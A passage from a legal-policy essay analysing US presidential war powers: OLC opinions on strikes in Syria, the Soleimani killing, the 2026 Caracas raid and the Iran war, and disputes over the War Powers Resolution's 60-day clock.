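Congress also knew what presidents were doing. It received their reports, held hearings, and funded the forces they used. That funding is some evidence of tolerance, because Congress can attach conditions to military spending and in 1973 ended the bombing of Cambodia by cutting off the money. Members may, however, keep funding an operation only because they are unwilling to leave troops without supplies. Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor who testified for the Senate bill, went too far when he told senators that funding a war already under way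 no more ratifies it than paying the president's salary does.

The defenders' most practical argument is that somebody needs a rule. The Constitution does not explain what counts as declaring war, and courts have long avoided the question, especially when members of Congress sue, as Defense One (2026) points out. Rehnquist argued in 1970 that the framers "painted with a broad brush" and left the three branches to fill in the detail. A government lawyer with an hour to answer cannot wait for a judge, but can compare the situation with past cases. The critics' rule is to ask Congress whenever the country is not under attack. Congress can act quickly when it agrees. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though those were unusually easy votes. When Congress is divided, the critics' rule means that the United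 States does not fight, which they believe is what the framers intended.

### What would count as refusing to acquiesce

If presidents gain power when Congress acquiesces, they should not gain it when Congress objects. The two sides therefore need to agree on what counts as an objection, and Congress has tried several kinds.

| Year | What Congress did | Did it become law? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
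| 1848 | The House declared that President Polk had begun the war with Mexico unconstitutionally | No | Congress had already declared the war |
| 1969 | The Senate resolved, 70 to 16, that commitments to foreign powers need action by both branches | No | Nixon sent forces into Cambodia the next year without asking Congress |
| 1971 | Both houses repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution | Yes | Nixon continued the Vietnam War |
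| 1973 | Both houses cut off money for bombing Cambodia | Yes | The bombing ended |
| 1973 | Both houses passed the War Powers Resolution over a veto | Yes | Executive lawyers read it narrowly |
| 2019 | Both houses voted to end American involvement in hostilities in Yemen | No, because of a veto | American support continued |
| 2020 | Both houses voted against unauthorized hostilities with Iran | No, because of a veto | The vote had no binding effect |

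One possible standard is that only a law counts as an objection by Congress. This is clear, but it favors presidents too much, because a president can usually block the objection with a veto and then cite Congress's failure to legislate as proof that it agreed. Practice would then not show what Congress thought.

The opposite standard, under which any protest counts, is no better. Some member of Congress objects to almost every use of force, so no practice would qualify, not even the rescues that most critics accept.

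The standard that fits *Noel Canning* best is a vote by a house as a body. By that measure, Congress objected in 2019 and 2020, and again in June 2026, when both houses voted to end the Iran war. Just Security treats the vetoed 2020 resolution as an important record of Congress's view of the law. Failed votes are harder for the critics to explain. By April 30, 2026, six attempts to stop the Iran war had failed. Jordan Tama, a political scientist quoted in The New Republic's *Congress Won't Act on the Iran Strikes. That Doesn't Make Them Legal*, observes that members worried about unauthorized wars have not been able to win the majorities they need. Bridgeman and Hathaway reply that the president had to win approval, and that Congress had no duty to vote against the war. A failed motion to stop a war is not a vote for it, but a defender of practice can fairly say that a majority could have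 objected and did not.

The critics' best example of a congressional objection is the War Powers Resolution itself. In 1995 the House voted 217 to 201 against repealing the core of the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). Practice since 1973 therefore gives presidents very little support for fighting past 60 days without congressional approval.

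For shorter operations, the evidence is more mixed. OLC treats section 2(c) as only a statement of Congress's opinion, but that opinion is what matters if the question is whether Congress acquiesced. The section is imperfect evidence, since its list omits rescues that even the statute's supporters thought lawful. The objection has also weakened over time, because Congress has let many short strikes pass without a vote in either house. The draft resolution on Iran published by Executive Functions would address this problem by having Congress restate its view of the Constitution, this time about a particular war. On the present record, practice supports short rescues well, but it gives much weaker support for even a brief surprise attack on another country.

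### Rescues and reprisals

Finucane and Bridgeman, in Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026), accept that presidents may repel attacks alone and "perhaps" rescue Americans in danger. This concession barely weakens their case, because rescues are usually short. They cite a New York University database of reports to Congress, in which presidents described nearly 40 operations involving hostilities as rescues, protection of Americans or responses to threats. Thirty of these ended within one or two days. Because the descriptions are the presidents' own, some of the operations may not have been truly defensive, but the figures suggest that real emergencies rarely need anything close to 60 days. Finucane and Bridgeman support bills that would cut the 60-day period to 20 days, and think less than a week would be enough.

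They want a short limit even for self-defense because a president can invite an attack. They recall that William Barr, as Deputy Attorney General, suggested this kind of theory to President George H. W. Bush as a way to fight the Gulf War without Congress's approval. Other critics would do more than change the number of days. Poole proposes an amendment that would enforce the limit through Congress's control of spending, and Molly Nixon (2026), in *25 Years of the Post–9/11 War Powers Presidency*, would replace the statute.

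The critics' sources differ more on reprisals. The 1973 Senate bill would have let a president retaliate without Congress's approval for an attack on the United States itself, but only repel or forestall an attack on American forces abroad, and forestall it only if it was imminent. The House bill that Finucane and Bridgeman favor would let a president repel a sudden attack or respond to an immediate threat of one, and does not mention retaliation. Under either bill, a president who wanted to punish a foreign government after the danger had passed would usually have to ask Congress first. Harmon concluded the opposite in his 1980 opinion.

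## Whether the test for "war" rules anything out

Critics think a president should ask Congress before attacking almost anyone who is not attacking Americans, while OLC would require this only for an operation large enough to be a war in the constitutional sense. The practical difference between these rules depends on what OLC would count as a war, and it did not find one in Haiti, Bosnia or Libya. Its later opinions cover a missile strike that lasted minutes, the killing of an Iranian general, and a raid that removed a foreign president from his capital.

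### Three targets in Syria

On April 7, 2018, the Syrian government attacked Duma, a suburb of Damascus, with chemical weapons and killed dozens of people. Six days later, Trump ordered strikes on three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons program. In coordination with Britain and France, the United States launched 105 missiles from the sea, which all hit within a few minutes. Steven Engel, who led the Office of Legal Counsel, had approved the plan orally beforehand. He gave his reasons on May 31 in the office's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018).

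Lederman had thought a strike like this unprecedented when Obama proposed one in 2013, and Engel largely agreed with him about the history. Engel relied on three national interests: regional stability, limiting a humanitarian disaster, and deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons. He knew of no president before Trump who had used the third to justify force under American law. The only direct precedent was therefore Trump's own use of it a year before, when he fired 58 missiles at a Syrian airfield. According to WRAL's *Trump Had Power to Attack Syria Without Congress, Justice Dept. Memo Says*, the administration never publicly explained its legal authority for that attack.

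The lack of precedent did not trouble Engel, because he read the national interest requirement as easy to meet. Its aim, he wrote, is "not to evaluate the worth of the interests at stake", which he considered more a question of policy than of law. OLC sets out the president's reasons and compares them with those in its earlier opinions. By 2018 the earlier reasons included protecting Americans and their property, helping allies, supporting the United Nations, keeping a region stable and relieving humanitarian disasters. It is hard to think of an operation a president would want to order that serves none of these. Within the executive branch, at least, this settled the argument between Lederman and Spiro in Spiro's favor and left the scale of the fighting as the only limit on the president.

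Engel could easily argue that the operation was limited in scale. The plan involved no ground troops, and no American aircraft entered Syrian airspace. The mission had three targets, took several hours, and did not aim to overthrow the government. Engel also asked whether the strikes might start a larger conflict with Syria or its allies, Russia and Iran. Military planners had chosen targets away from Russian forces, used an existing channel with Russia to keep aircraft apart, and timed the missiles for about 4 a.m. to reduce deaths. Officials advised OLC that escalation was unlikely, and OLC reviewed material supporting that advice.

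If any attack on another country falls short of war, this one did, so it does little to show where the limit lies. Engel gave great weight to the absence of ground troops and repeated Dellinger's warning that they are a "more problematic" kind of intervention. But he also pointed out that OLC had approved ground deployments in Haiti, Bosnia and Somalia. The absence of ground troops therefore helps an operation pass the test but is not required.

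Engel was firmer than Krass about whether the president needs Congress's approval for an operation that amounts to war. Krass had written that such an operation "may" need approval. Engel repeated that line, but he also wrote that Congress's powers "oblige" the president to seek approval before taking the country into a war. Yet his list of precedents includes Truman's defense of South Korea and Kennedy's introduction of forces into Vietnam. If those were proper uses of the president's own power, it isn't clear which wars the obligation covers. Engel also shortened section 8(d)(1) as Dellinger and Krass had, leaving out the words that protect Congress's authority.

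Goldsmith (2018), in *The New OLC Opinion on Syria*, thought Engel's opinion took an extraordinarily broad view of the president's power to order air strikes. But he found that it followed straightforwardly from opinions written under Obama, so administrations of both parties contributed to that breadth. The public learned about one of the Obama opinions only when Engel's appeared.

### The killing of Soleimani

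On January 2, 2020, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani in Iraq. He commanded the Qods Force, the part of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that arms and directs militias abroad. In *January 2020 Airstrike in Iraq Against Qassem Soleimani* (2020), Engel recorded the Office of Legal Counsel's advice. The government has blacked out much of the memo's 22 pages, but the main steps of the argument are still legible.

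Engel began by describing a series of attacks. Militias backed by the Qods Force had fired rockets at bases in Iraq where Americans worked, and on December 27 one of these militias killed an American contractor. Four days later, a demonstration by militia groups at the American embassy in Baghdad turned violent. Senior officials had concluded that Soleimani was "actively developing plans" for more attacks on Americans.

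That gave Engel a defensive justification, and he could have stopped there, since even most critics accept some presidential power to protect Americans. He thought this operation still called for the nature, scope and duration test, which OLC had used for operations with other purposes. OLC applied the test even to a strike that the president was defending as protection for American troops, which is a modest point in the test's favor.

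The strike was small, so the main question was how Iran would respond. Engel noted that Iran had a large arsenal of ballistic missiles, as well as small boats, naval mines and anti-ship missiles. But the president's national security team advised that the strike was unlikely to lead to full-scale war and might calm the conflict by deterring further attacks. On January 7 Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq. The missiles injured Americans but killed none, and Iran's foreign minister announced that Iran was not seeking war. Engel, writing two months later, cited this as support for the forecast. The forecast held up in the short term, but it came from the president's own advisers, and OLC had no independent way to check it.

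Engel also advised that Trump could rely on the 2002 law authorizing the Iraq war, which the executive branch had long read as covering terrorist threats coming from Iraq. OLC therefore did not have to base its whole argument on the president's own power.

His conclusion about that power differed slightly from the one on Syria. In 2018 he had written that the strikes "did not rise to the level of a 'war'". In 2020 he concluded that the president "could reasonably determine" that the hostilities directly resulting from the strike would not rise to that level. With this wording, OLC began to defer to presidents on whether an operation is a war, as it had long done on whether an operation serves the national interest.

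### The raid on Caracas

On the night of January 2, 2026, American helicopters carried about 200 special operations troops to Fort Tiuna, a military base in Caracas, where they seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife. About 150 aircraft took part, according to *U.S. Was Primed To Destroy Three Venezuelan Airfields* (Trevithick, 2026). American forces killed an estimated 75 to 100 people. Cuba acknowledged losing 32 of its officers, and at least seven Americans were wounded.

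T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, signed a 22-page opinion on the plan to capture Maduro on December 23. Pompilio (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* that the Justice Department released a heavily redacted copy on January 13. The White House had asked Gaiser whether the president could order the military to help law enforcement bring Maduro to the United States for trial. He answered yes. Newsday (2026) found five reasons in the opinion, including the seriousness of the drug-trafficking charges and the resistance that the arresting officers would face, because OLC had been told to assume that another country had sent up to 200 armed guards to protect Maduro.

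The fullest critique of the opinion is Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*. By its account, Gaiser found no established test for using the military to support law enforcement abroad on the president's own authority, so he turned to the test for war. He then conceded a remarkable number of facts that had counted against presidents in OLC's earlier opinions:

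- The raid would put "boots on the ground", which he called the type of force most likely to need Congress's approval.
- American forces would carry out a "preparatory bombardment" before the troops arrived.
- As many as 75 anti-aircraft sites might lie along the route. Gaiser expected "heavy resistance" and wrote that Venezuela had weapons able to shoot down the helicopters.
- A change of regime was an "inevitable" result.
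- Military commanders had not advised that Maduro's actions were a direct or imminent threat to American forces.

The figure of about 150 aircraft comes from reporting on the raid. It is not one of these concessions, because the government blacked out the aircraft and troop numbers in the opinion.

Gaiser thought that even losing the entire strike force was unlikely to produce the "sustained casualties" of a constitutional war, and noted that the United States had suffered 40,934 casualties in Vietnam. A force of about 200 is roughly half of one percent of that number. The comparison shows that the raid would be far smaller than Vietnam, but it does not help locate the point at which a smaller conflict becomes a war. It also leaves presidents a great deal of room to use force without asking Congress. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution because it thought Vietnam had shown that presidents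 needed to ask much earlier.

The comparison does contain a better argument, which concerns duration. Krass had defined war partly by exposure to significant risk "over a substantial period", and a raid that ends the same night does not meet that description, however dangerous it is. But in his letter on Haiti, Dellinger had asked whether Americans might suffer or inflict *substantial* casualties. Gaiser's emphasis on sustained casualties allows a president to risk heavy losses without congressional approval if they all happen quickly.

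Gaiser called the possibility of a wider war the hardest part of his analysis. American losses might lead the president to order a larger attack, or Maduro's removal might leave Venezuela in disorder. When OLC asked about both dangers, officials assured the office that they had "no contingency plan" for a substantial and sustained operation, or for occupying the country if civil unrest followed. Gaiser wrote that OLC could not speculate about how the president would react to heavy losses. He relied on the assurances to set both dangers aside, writing that the government did not currently plan any action that would amount to war in the constitutional sense.

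Just Security calls this a theory of "not war by virtue of not planning", and the criticism is fair. In 2018 Engel counted careful planning in the president's favor because it made escalation less likely, but in 2025 Gaiser counted the absence of a plan in the president's favor. An official who wants OLC's approval now has a reason not to prepare for things going wrong. Gaiser could still reasonably ask what the government intended, since a plan to invade would have been strong evidence of a coming war. But the test depends on what OLC can anticipate, and a government can end up in a war it didn't plan.

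The assurances also soon came into doubt. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* recounts that after the raid, Trump spoke of controlling Venezuela's government and oil industry, potentially for years, and the administration suggested that it might attack again. OLC had approved an operation lasting hours on the understanding that no occupation was planned, and Gaiser's reasoning does not cover controlling a country for years.

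Finally, Gaiser wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that the raid was something less than war, but did not reach that conclusion himself. Just Security presents this as a break with earlier opinions, in which OLC made the decision. The break began with Engel's wording on Soleimani, but "likely" weakened the standard further. A lawyer can believe that an operation is a war and still think that a president could probably conclude otherwise, so if that is enough for approval, the president decides where the limit is.

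### Troops and bombardment together

The plan for Venezuela involved both troops and bombardment, whereas Dellinger's opinion on Haiti had allowed troops without bombardment and Krass's opinion on Libya had allowed the reverse. Just Security accuses Gaiser of taking the power each opinion supported and ignoring the constraint that came with it.

Each part of the raid, taken alone, was smaller than something OLC had already allowed. Gaiser acknowledged that the bombardment might count toward calling the operation a war, but answered that it fell well short of the one in Libya. The comparison is sensible by quantity, since the American-led campaign in Libya used more than 600 missiles and guided bombs in just over a week. But Krass had relied on the fact that no troops would follow the Libya bombing, as well as on its size. The troop numbers are just as easy to excuse, because 200 soldiers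 for a few hours is very little beside the 20,000 that Dellinger approved for Haiti.

The conclusion may still be defensible, even though the reasoning is poor. A helicopter raid planned to leave within hours meets much of Dellinger's concern that ground troops are hard to bring home. The argument that the bombing served only to get the helicopters in and out safely, not to start a conquest, would also meet much of it. These points make the raid look less like a war than the combination of troops and bombs alone suggests. They do not address the planned removal of a head of state, which Engel had treated as a warning sign when he noted that the Syria strikes did not seek regime change.

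Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, attacks Gaiser's sources. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without concern for whether they are true. Gaiser said he would look to the Constitution for the limits of the president's authority, but then cited two OLC opinions, on Syria and Libya. Maurer summarizes the reasoning as "the president may do this because OLC said that earlier presidents could." He credits Gaiser with admitting weaknesses in the evidence against Maduro, and he does not claim that the opinion's conclusion must be wrong.

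The objection is a little too strong as a point about citation. Engel's Syria opinion discusses the constitutional text, statements from the founding period and Supreme Court cases, and a lawyer who cites it does not have to repeat that discussion. But Engel and Krass used those materials to defend attacks without troops, and citing their opinions does not explain why the same materials support an attack with troops.

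### The case that the test still has a limit

Defenders answer that OLC decides one operation at a time. Gaiser tied his conclusion to the facts officials presented on December 22, in a passage KEYT quoted. A change in the plan would require new advice. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, makes the simplest version of the argument in its brief *Military Action and Venezuela*. The brief denies that the raid was an act of war and stresses that it left no sustained American force in the country.

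Some critics of OLC's precedents also think the raid fits them. A Lawfare analysis concluded that the operation "colorably" fell within the very broad authority the executive branch claims, meaning a lawyer could plausibly argue that it did. It also said that the "second wave" Trump was threatening, which could include ground troops, would raise harder questions even under the administration's own reasoning.

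The defense is persuasive for short operations. A strike on three buildings, a strike on one man and a raid lasting a few hours are far from what most people mean by a war, and approving them does not commit OLC to approving the invasion of a large country. OLC has also said repeatedly in its opinions that large, long wars are different. According to Executive Functions, OLC's 2014 opinion on attacking the Islamic State, the armed group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, explained that a president must get Congress's approval first if the planned operations amount to war.

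But a limit that OLC states in every opinion and never applies is hard to measure. Each approval also makes the next one easier. Just Security points out that OLC tends to write down its approvals but not its refusals, and that it weighs factors without drawing clear lines, so later lawyers can combine the most helpful parts of earlier opinions. The Venezuela opinion is the best example so far. An operation much larger than any of these three began eight weeks after the raid, and it is a better test of whether the limit exists.

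### The Iran war

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The State Department's legal adviser, quoted in Daily Alert's *U.S. State Department Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's "Aggression"* (2026), said the American aims included destroying Iran's offensive missiles, its missile production, and its "navy and other security infrastructure". The campaign was also meant to prevent Iran from ever having nuclear weapons.

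| | Syria, 2018 | Soleimani, 2020 | Venezuela, 2026 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Three chemical weapons sites | One general | Maduro, and the defenses around him | Missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure |
| Length | Several hours | One strike | Several hours | More than five weeks before a ceasefire, with fighting afterwards |
| Effect on the other government | None intended | None intended | President seized | Supreme leader killed |
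| Risk of a wider war | Officials thought it low | Officials thought it low | No plan for a longer war | Iran attacked American targets, its neighbors and shipping |
| OLC's conclusion | Not a war | President could reasonably find it was not | President "likely could conclude" it was not | No opinion known to be public |

The aims alone distinguish Iran from the other three. In 2018, Engel satisfied himself that the Syria mission was not open-ended and was confined to chemical weapons sites. An effort to destroy a country's navy and missile forces is an attack on its main defenses, and it gives the government little reason to limit its response.

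Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at American targets, neighboring countries and ships, and disrupted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, ThePrint reported. OLC had good warning of this, because its own files included Engel's 2020 description of Iran's missiles, boats and mines. Engel accepted then that killing one general was unlikely to cause a full-scale war, but officials would have needed much stronger evidence to say the same about killing the supreme leader and trying to destroy the country's military power.

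The length of the fighting can be argued either way. It lasted 39 days before the ceasefire of April 8, about half as long as the 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo, which Krass had treated as a precedent in 2011. If planners expected a short campaign from the air and sea, a lawyer could have argued on February 27 that presidents had carried out longer operations without authorization from Congress. But the ceasefire did not end the war. Caldwell (2026), in *Iran Fighting Intensifies With Congress Divided on War Power Questions*, described the two countries trading attacks in June. On November 20, Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *What Can Congress Do to Stop the Iran War?*, were still discussing how Congress could end it.

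The forces and money involved were also much larger. Project Freedom, the escort operation in May, involved 15,000 service members, about 75 times the number of troops who landed in Caracas. *Operation Epic Fury/Operation Roaring Lion*, a Just Security collection of articles on the war, gave an early cost estimate of around $2 billion a day. The White House budget director later gave a figure of about $30 billion, which implies a lower daily average but is still a very large sum for something short of a war. Spending is not a direct factor in OLC's test, but it gives some idea of the scale of the fighting.

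The Iran war fits Krass's definition of war, a prolonged and substantial engagement, better than any operation in OLC's public opinions from Haiti to Venezuela. The administration's best answer is that the test applies to the engagement expected at the outset, and officials may honestly have expected a quick victory. That defense works only if their forecast was reasonable, which nobody outside the government can judge without seeing what officials told OLC.

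The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) does not appear to have published an opinion on starting the war with Iran. In mid-March 2026 its *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room*, a web page for documents it chooses to release, listed the Venezuela and Soleimani opinions but none on Iran. Senators were still asking for any such opinion in June. The State Department published a long legal defense of the war on April 21, but it addressed international law, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*. That is a separate question from whether Trump needed Congress's approval.

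OLC probably gave some advice, in writing or otherwise. In *On the Gaiser Nomination*, Fidell and Lepper (2026), two specialists in military law who oppose making Gaiser a judge, call him the administration's chief source of legal advice justifying the war. If he applied the usual test and found that the campaign was not a war, then the test permits a president to try to destroy another country's navy and missile forces without a vote in Congress. He may instead have relied on a theory that the president can start even a full-scale war alone, in which case the limit did not matter. If he advised that the campaign was a war and Trump went ahead anyway, the test gave the right answer but did not stop the campaign.

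### What OLC has forbidden

In the public opinions that apply this test, OLC has never told a president that an operation was a war and needed Congress's approval first. It approved 20,000 troops in two countries, an air campaign, a missile strike on a government, the killing of a foreign general and the capture of a foreign president.

This record is biased toward approval, because a president who hears "no" in a meeting may drop the plan, and then OLC has little reason to write an opinion. Lawyers may also have persuaded officials to make an operation smaller before anyone described it on paper. Presidents went to Congress before both wars with Iraq, perhaps partly because of legal doubts. These possibilities make it unsafe to say that the test has never restrained anyone, though they are not evidence that it has.

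A planned, long ground war against a capable enemy is the operation the test most plausibly forbids. Dellinger was inclined to put the 1991 Gulf War in that category, and OLC's warnings about ground troops all suggest the same limit. But OLC's 2002 opinion on Iraq would have let a president fight a full-scale war there without Congress's authorization. In a letter urging the Attorney General to consider withdrawing several OLC opinions, Senator Richard Durbin correctly argued that the 2002 opinion is inconsistent with OLC's own rule that a war needs such authorization.

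## When the 60-day clock stops

The War Powers Resolution required Trump to end the war with Iran by May 1, 2026, unless Congress authorized it or he claimed extra time to withdraw. This deadline applied whatever advice OLC gave about starting the war. Congress had not authorized it, and more than five weeks of fighting were hard to describe as too limited to count as hostilities. The administration argued instead that the hostilities had already ended, so the 60-day clock had stopped.

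Anderson calls this the "intermittent hostilities" argument, and presidents of both parties have used it. Under this argument, the 60-day clock stops when the fighting that started it ends. If fighting breaks out again, the president must send Congress a new report within 48 hours, and a new 60-day clock starts. Brian Finucane calls the method "salami slicing" because it divides a long conflict into pieces that each fit within the deadline.

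The reading that the clock can stop has to be right in some cases. Section 5(b) ties its deadline to a particular report and requires the president to end the use of forces that the report covered. If the clock could never stop, Trump's 2018 strikes on Syria would have violated section 5(b) merely because they came more than 60 days after his 2017 strike.

But if any pause could reset the clock, the deadline would constrain presidents very little. If a two-week break after 62 days of fighting were enough to reset it, a president could fight about four days out of every five, indefinitely. So the argument depends on how to tell the end of hostilities from a break in them, and Congress did not define either.

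### Separate reports for one conflict

The Reagan administration was the first to use this method, in the tanker war of 1987 and 1988. The United States had agreed to put American flags on Kuwaiti oil tankers to deter Iranian attacks, and its forces then clashed with Iran's several times. Reagan reported clashes to Congress separately, sometimes adding that he considered the matter closed. According to Finucane and Bridgeman in Just Security, this was a single conflict that lasted at least ten months, and the separate reports let the administration restart the clock with each exchange of fire.

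Reagan's lawyers had a reasonable case for treating each clash as finished once American forces had responded, because their claim of self-defense ended then. But the government later described the same events differently, when Iran sued over American attacks on its oil platforms. The United States said the International Court of Justice should judge its actions against a "recurring pattern of attacks", not just the latest one.

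The lawyer Todd Buchwald noticed the tension between these positions. They do not strictly contradict each other, because they answer different legal questions. But if Iran's attacks formed a recurring pattern, American commanders in the Gulf had good reason to expect another attack, and the statute also covers forces that face imminent hostilities.

President Obama reported the early operations against the Islamic State in 2014 separately. They had distinct purposes, such as relieving the siege of Mount Sinjar and protecting the Mosul Dam, and Finucane and Bridgeman accept that separate reporting was a good faith effort. But by August and September, Obama was sending reports almost weekly about what was becoming a continuous campaign. The administration then claimed instead that Congress had already authorized the campaign in its 2001 law against those responsible for September 11, a legal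 basis for fighting that did not depend on treating each round of strikes as the last.

The Biden administration used this method again in Iraq and Syria. Between October 2023 and January 2024, it sent Congress repeated reports about strikes on Iran-backed militias that had attacked American troops. Each strike responded to a particular attack, which made the episodes look separate, but the troops stayed in place and the militias kept attacking them.

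The claim that the last round of strikes had ended the hostilities was harder to make about Yemen, because Biden said that the attacks on the Houthis would continue. His administration relied mainly on a self-defense argument there.

Anderson finds that earlier administrations generally used the intermittent-hostilities argument only for actions they could plausibly present as independent, with no clear expectation of more fighting. They also reported each incident to preserve the argument. In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration neither limited the argument to such actions nor reported each incident.

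### Iran's first deadline

Trump reported the strikes of February 28 to Congress on March 2, so the first clock ran from that date. On April 7, the clock's 36th day, he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. The navy began blockading Iranian ports on April 13. On April 19 the destroyer *Spruance* fired its five-inch gun into the engine room of an Iranian ship, the *Touska*, and marines descended from helicopters to seize it.

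On April 30, a day before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that he would defer to the White House's lawyers but understood that the clock "pauses, or stops, in a ceasefire". Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, replied that he did not believe the statute would support that, Common Dreams reported.

If the clock only paused on April 7, Trump had used 36 of his 60 days and would have 24 left when fighting resumed. If it stopped, he would get a full 60 days the next time. The wording of section 5(b) counts against a pause because it measures the period in "calendar days", which pass whether or not fighting continues.

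Trump chose the more generous version. In his May 1 letter, he wrote that there had been "no exchange of fire" with Iran since April 7 and that the hostilities that began on February 28 "have terminated". Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) described the letter as confirming that the administration planned to reset the clock if the conflict resumed.

In the letter, Trump wrote that hostilities had begun on February 28, thereby accepting that the March 2 report had started a 60-day clock. Presidents usually avoid that concession. Trump could no longer argue, as some predecessors had, that his report came under a different part of section 4(a) and carried no deadline.

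The letter also contained evidence against its conclusion. Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran ‘terminated,’ Trump says in War Powers letter* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the threat from Iran to American forces "remains significant" and that the military was adjusting its forces in the region to meet it. He did not mention the blockade or the *Touska*. Goldsmith calls it "highly misleading" to claim "no exchange of fire", though a lawyer might argue that a destroyer shooting at a ship that does not shoot back is not an exchange. The same day, Trump told the crowd at a political event in Florida, "We're in a war".

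### The best case for the ceasefire argument

In Executive Functions, Goldsmith called the administration's reading "wrong but not crazy" and gave a fuller defense of it than Trump had in the letter. He wrote that if the April ceasefire had been a peace agreement and American forces had then begun to leave, hostilities would have been over by May 1 under almost any definition, and the deadline would not have applied.

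A genuine ceasefire can resemble that situation, and Goldsmith thought lawyers could combine two lines of precedent to defend treating it that way. They could cite the tanker war and the first strikes on the Islamic State to argue that a ceasefire closes one episode, so any later fighting opens another. They could also use Koh's defense of the Libya operation to argue that fighting can fall below the level of hostilities before it stops completely, and in Iran it had at least nominally stopped.

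There is also a practical case for letting a ceasefire stop the clock, which Goldsmith does not make. If a ceasefire never stopped the clock, a president who agreed to one on day 50 would still have to finish withdrawing or win a vote within ten days, even if peace talks were going well. That could weaken the American position in the talks. But the 30-day extension for withdrawal and Congress's power to lengthen the period already solve part of this problem. Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska, said on April 30 that she planned to introduce an authorization that would let the war continue within strict limits, so Trump had at least one possible sponsor for a vote.

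### Why a ceasefire may not be enough

Goldsmith nevertheless thought the administration's reading stretched the statute too far to be correct. His main reason was that section 4(a)(1) applies to forces in actual fighting and also to forces in a situation "where imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances". He concluded that the clock keeps running through a complete pause in the shooting if American forces are still in such a situation.

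Events in April and early May strongly suggested that hostilities had not ended. The United States was stopping ships bound for Iran's ports and had increased its forces in the region since the ceasefire. Iran was still using and threatening force nearby. On April 19, Trump threatened to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran if it did not make a deal. On May 4, three days after he told Congress that hostilities were over, American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six Iranian speedboats.

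In 1975, the State Department defined imminent hostilities as a serious risk from hostile fire. That definition gave the administration no basis for saying the 60-day clock had stopped. Anderson thinks it is hard to argue that the risk had gone away at any time since February 28.

Government lawyers had one helpful precedent. When American warships began escorting the reflagged tankers in 1987, the Reagan administration apparently concluded that hostilities were neither under way nor imminent, even though mines had damaged American ships. Goldsmith gave this precedent limited weight because Reagan's lawyers were deciding whether they had to report a new mission, while Trump's were deciding whether a war he had already reported was over. The American force and the threats of violence were also greater in 2026.

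Critics have to avoid defining imminent hostilities too broadly. If every dangerous standoff counted, the clock might run permanently in Korea, where American troops have faced a hostile army for more than 70 years. The words "clearly indicated by the circumstances" help prevent that result because they require more than a general possibility of war. That requirement is much easier to meet during a two-week ceasefire in a war less than six weeks old, with the president threatening to resume the bombing.

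### How the blockade fits

A blockade is harder to reconcile with the ceasefire argument than a large force waiting offshore, because a blockade is already a use of force. It works because merchant captains believe warships will fire on them if they refuse to turn back. By early May the military had turned back 45 commercial vessels, and what happened to the *Touska* had shown the risk of refusing.

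Finucane and Bridgeman point out that the Supreme Court, the Defense Department and OLC have all described blockades as acts of war. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, about President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the Court called the proclamation of a blockade "official and conclusive evidence" that a state of war exists. Aware of the word's significance, Kennedy called his naval operation around Cuba a "quarantine", and the first Bush administration avoided "blockade" when it used the navy against Iraq in 1990.

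This does not automatically settle what "hostilities" means in the War Powers Resolution. An executive lawyer could answer, as Koh did over Libya, that the statute uses its own term, which law-of-war concepts do not control. The lawyer would still have to address the House committee's broad description of hostilities, which clearly covers a blockade in which one side has already fired.

Under the narrower 1975 definition, the answer is less obvious, because American ships may turn vessels away for days without an exchange of fire. But the danger of fire is constant, so the blockade at least creates imminent hostilities. The administration might answer, much as it did for the boat strikes, that unarmed merchant crews can't hurt a warship. Iran's armed forces could, though, because American sailors were enforcing the blockade within reach of their missiles and drones.

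The administration also argued that the United States had been in hostilities with Iran since 1979, while claiming that it was not in hostilities in May 2026. In Just Security, Bridgeman and Hathaway accuse it of trying to have it both ways. If hostilities could continue through decades in which the two countries seldom fought, a ceasefire of a few weeks would not have ended them.

### A second clock in July

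On June 17 Trump and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding that was supposed to preserve the ceasefire while they negotiated. It failed within three weeks. Iran attacked commercial vessels in the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States resumed strikes on July 7. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated July 10. *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the administration saw the letter as opening a new 60-day window.

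The administration said that Iran's breach of the memorandum had created a new conflict, Berkemeyer reported in *Trump Restarts War Powers Clock With New Iran Campaign*. This was a better argument than the one Trump had made in May. Both governments had signed the memorandum, so there was more reason to believe they had meant to stop fighting. The July strikes also had their own immediate cause, and this time Trump sent a report.

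The claim of a new conflict still has serious problems. Ceasefires often fail because someone violates them, and the fighting that follows is naturally described as the old war resuming. Trump described it that way himself on July 10, when he declared on social media that the ceasefire was "OVER". His letter also didn't limit the renewed action to protecting ships. According to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026), he called the July 7 strikes "defensive" and "limited", but told Congress that forces stood ready to ensure that Iran's government "ceases being a threat". That goal is much closer to the aims of the February war than to a response to one attack on shipping.

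POGO found another inconsistency. The United States had also struck Iran in June 2025, and the administration did not treat the eight months of relative calm that followed, until February 2026, as the end of that conflict. It is difficult to see why the 20 days between the memorandum and the July strikes should count as the end of a much larger one.
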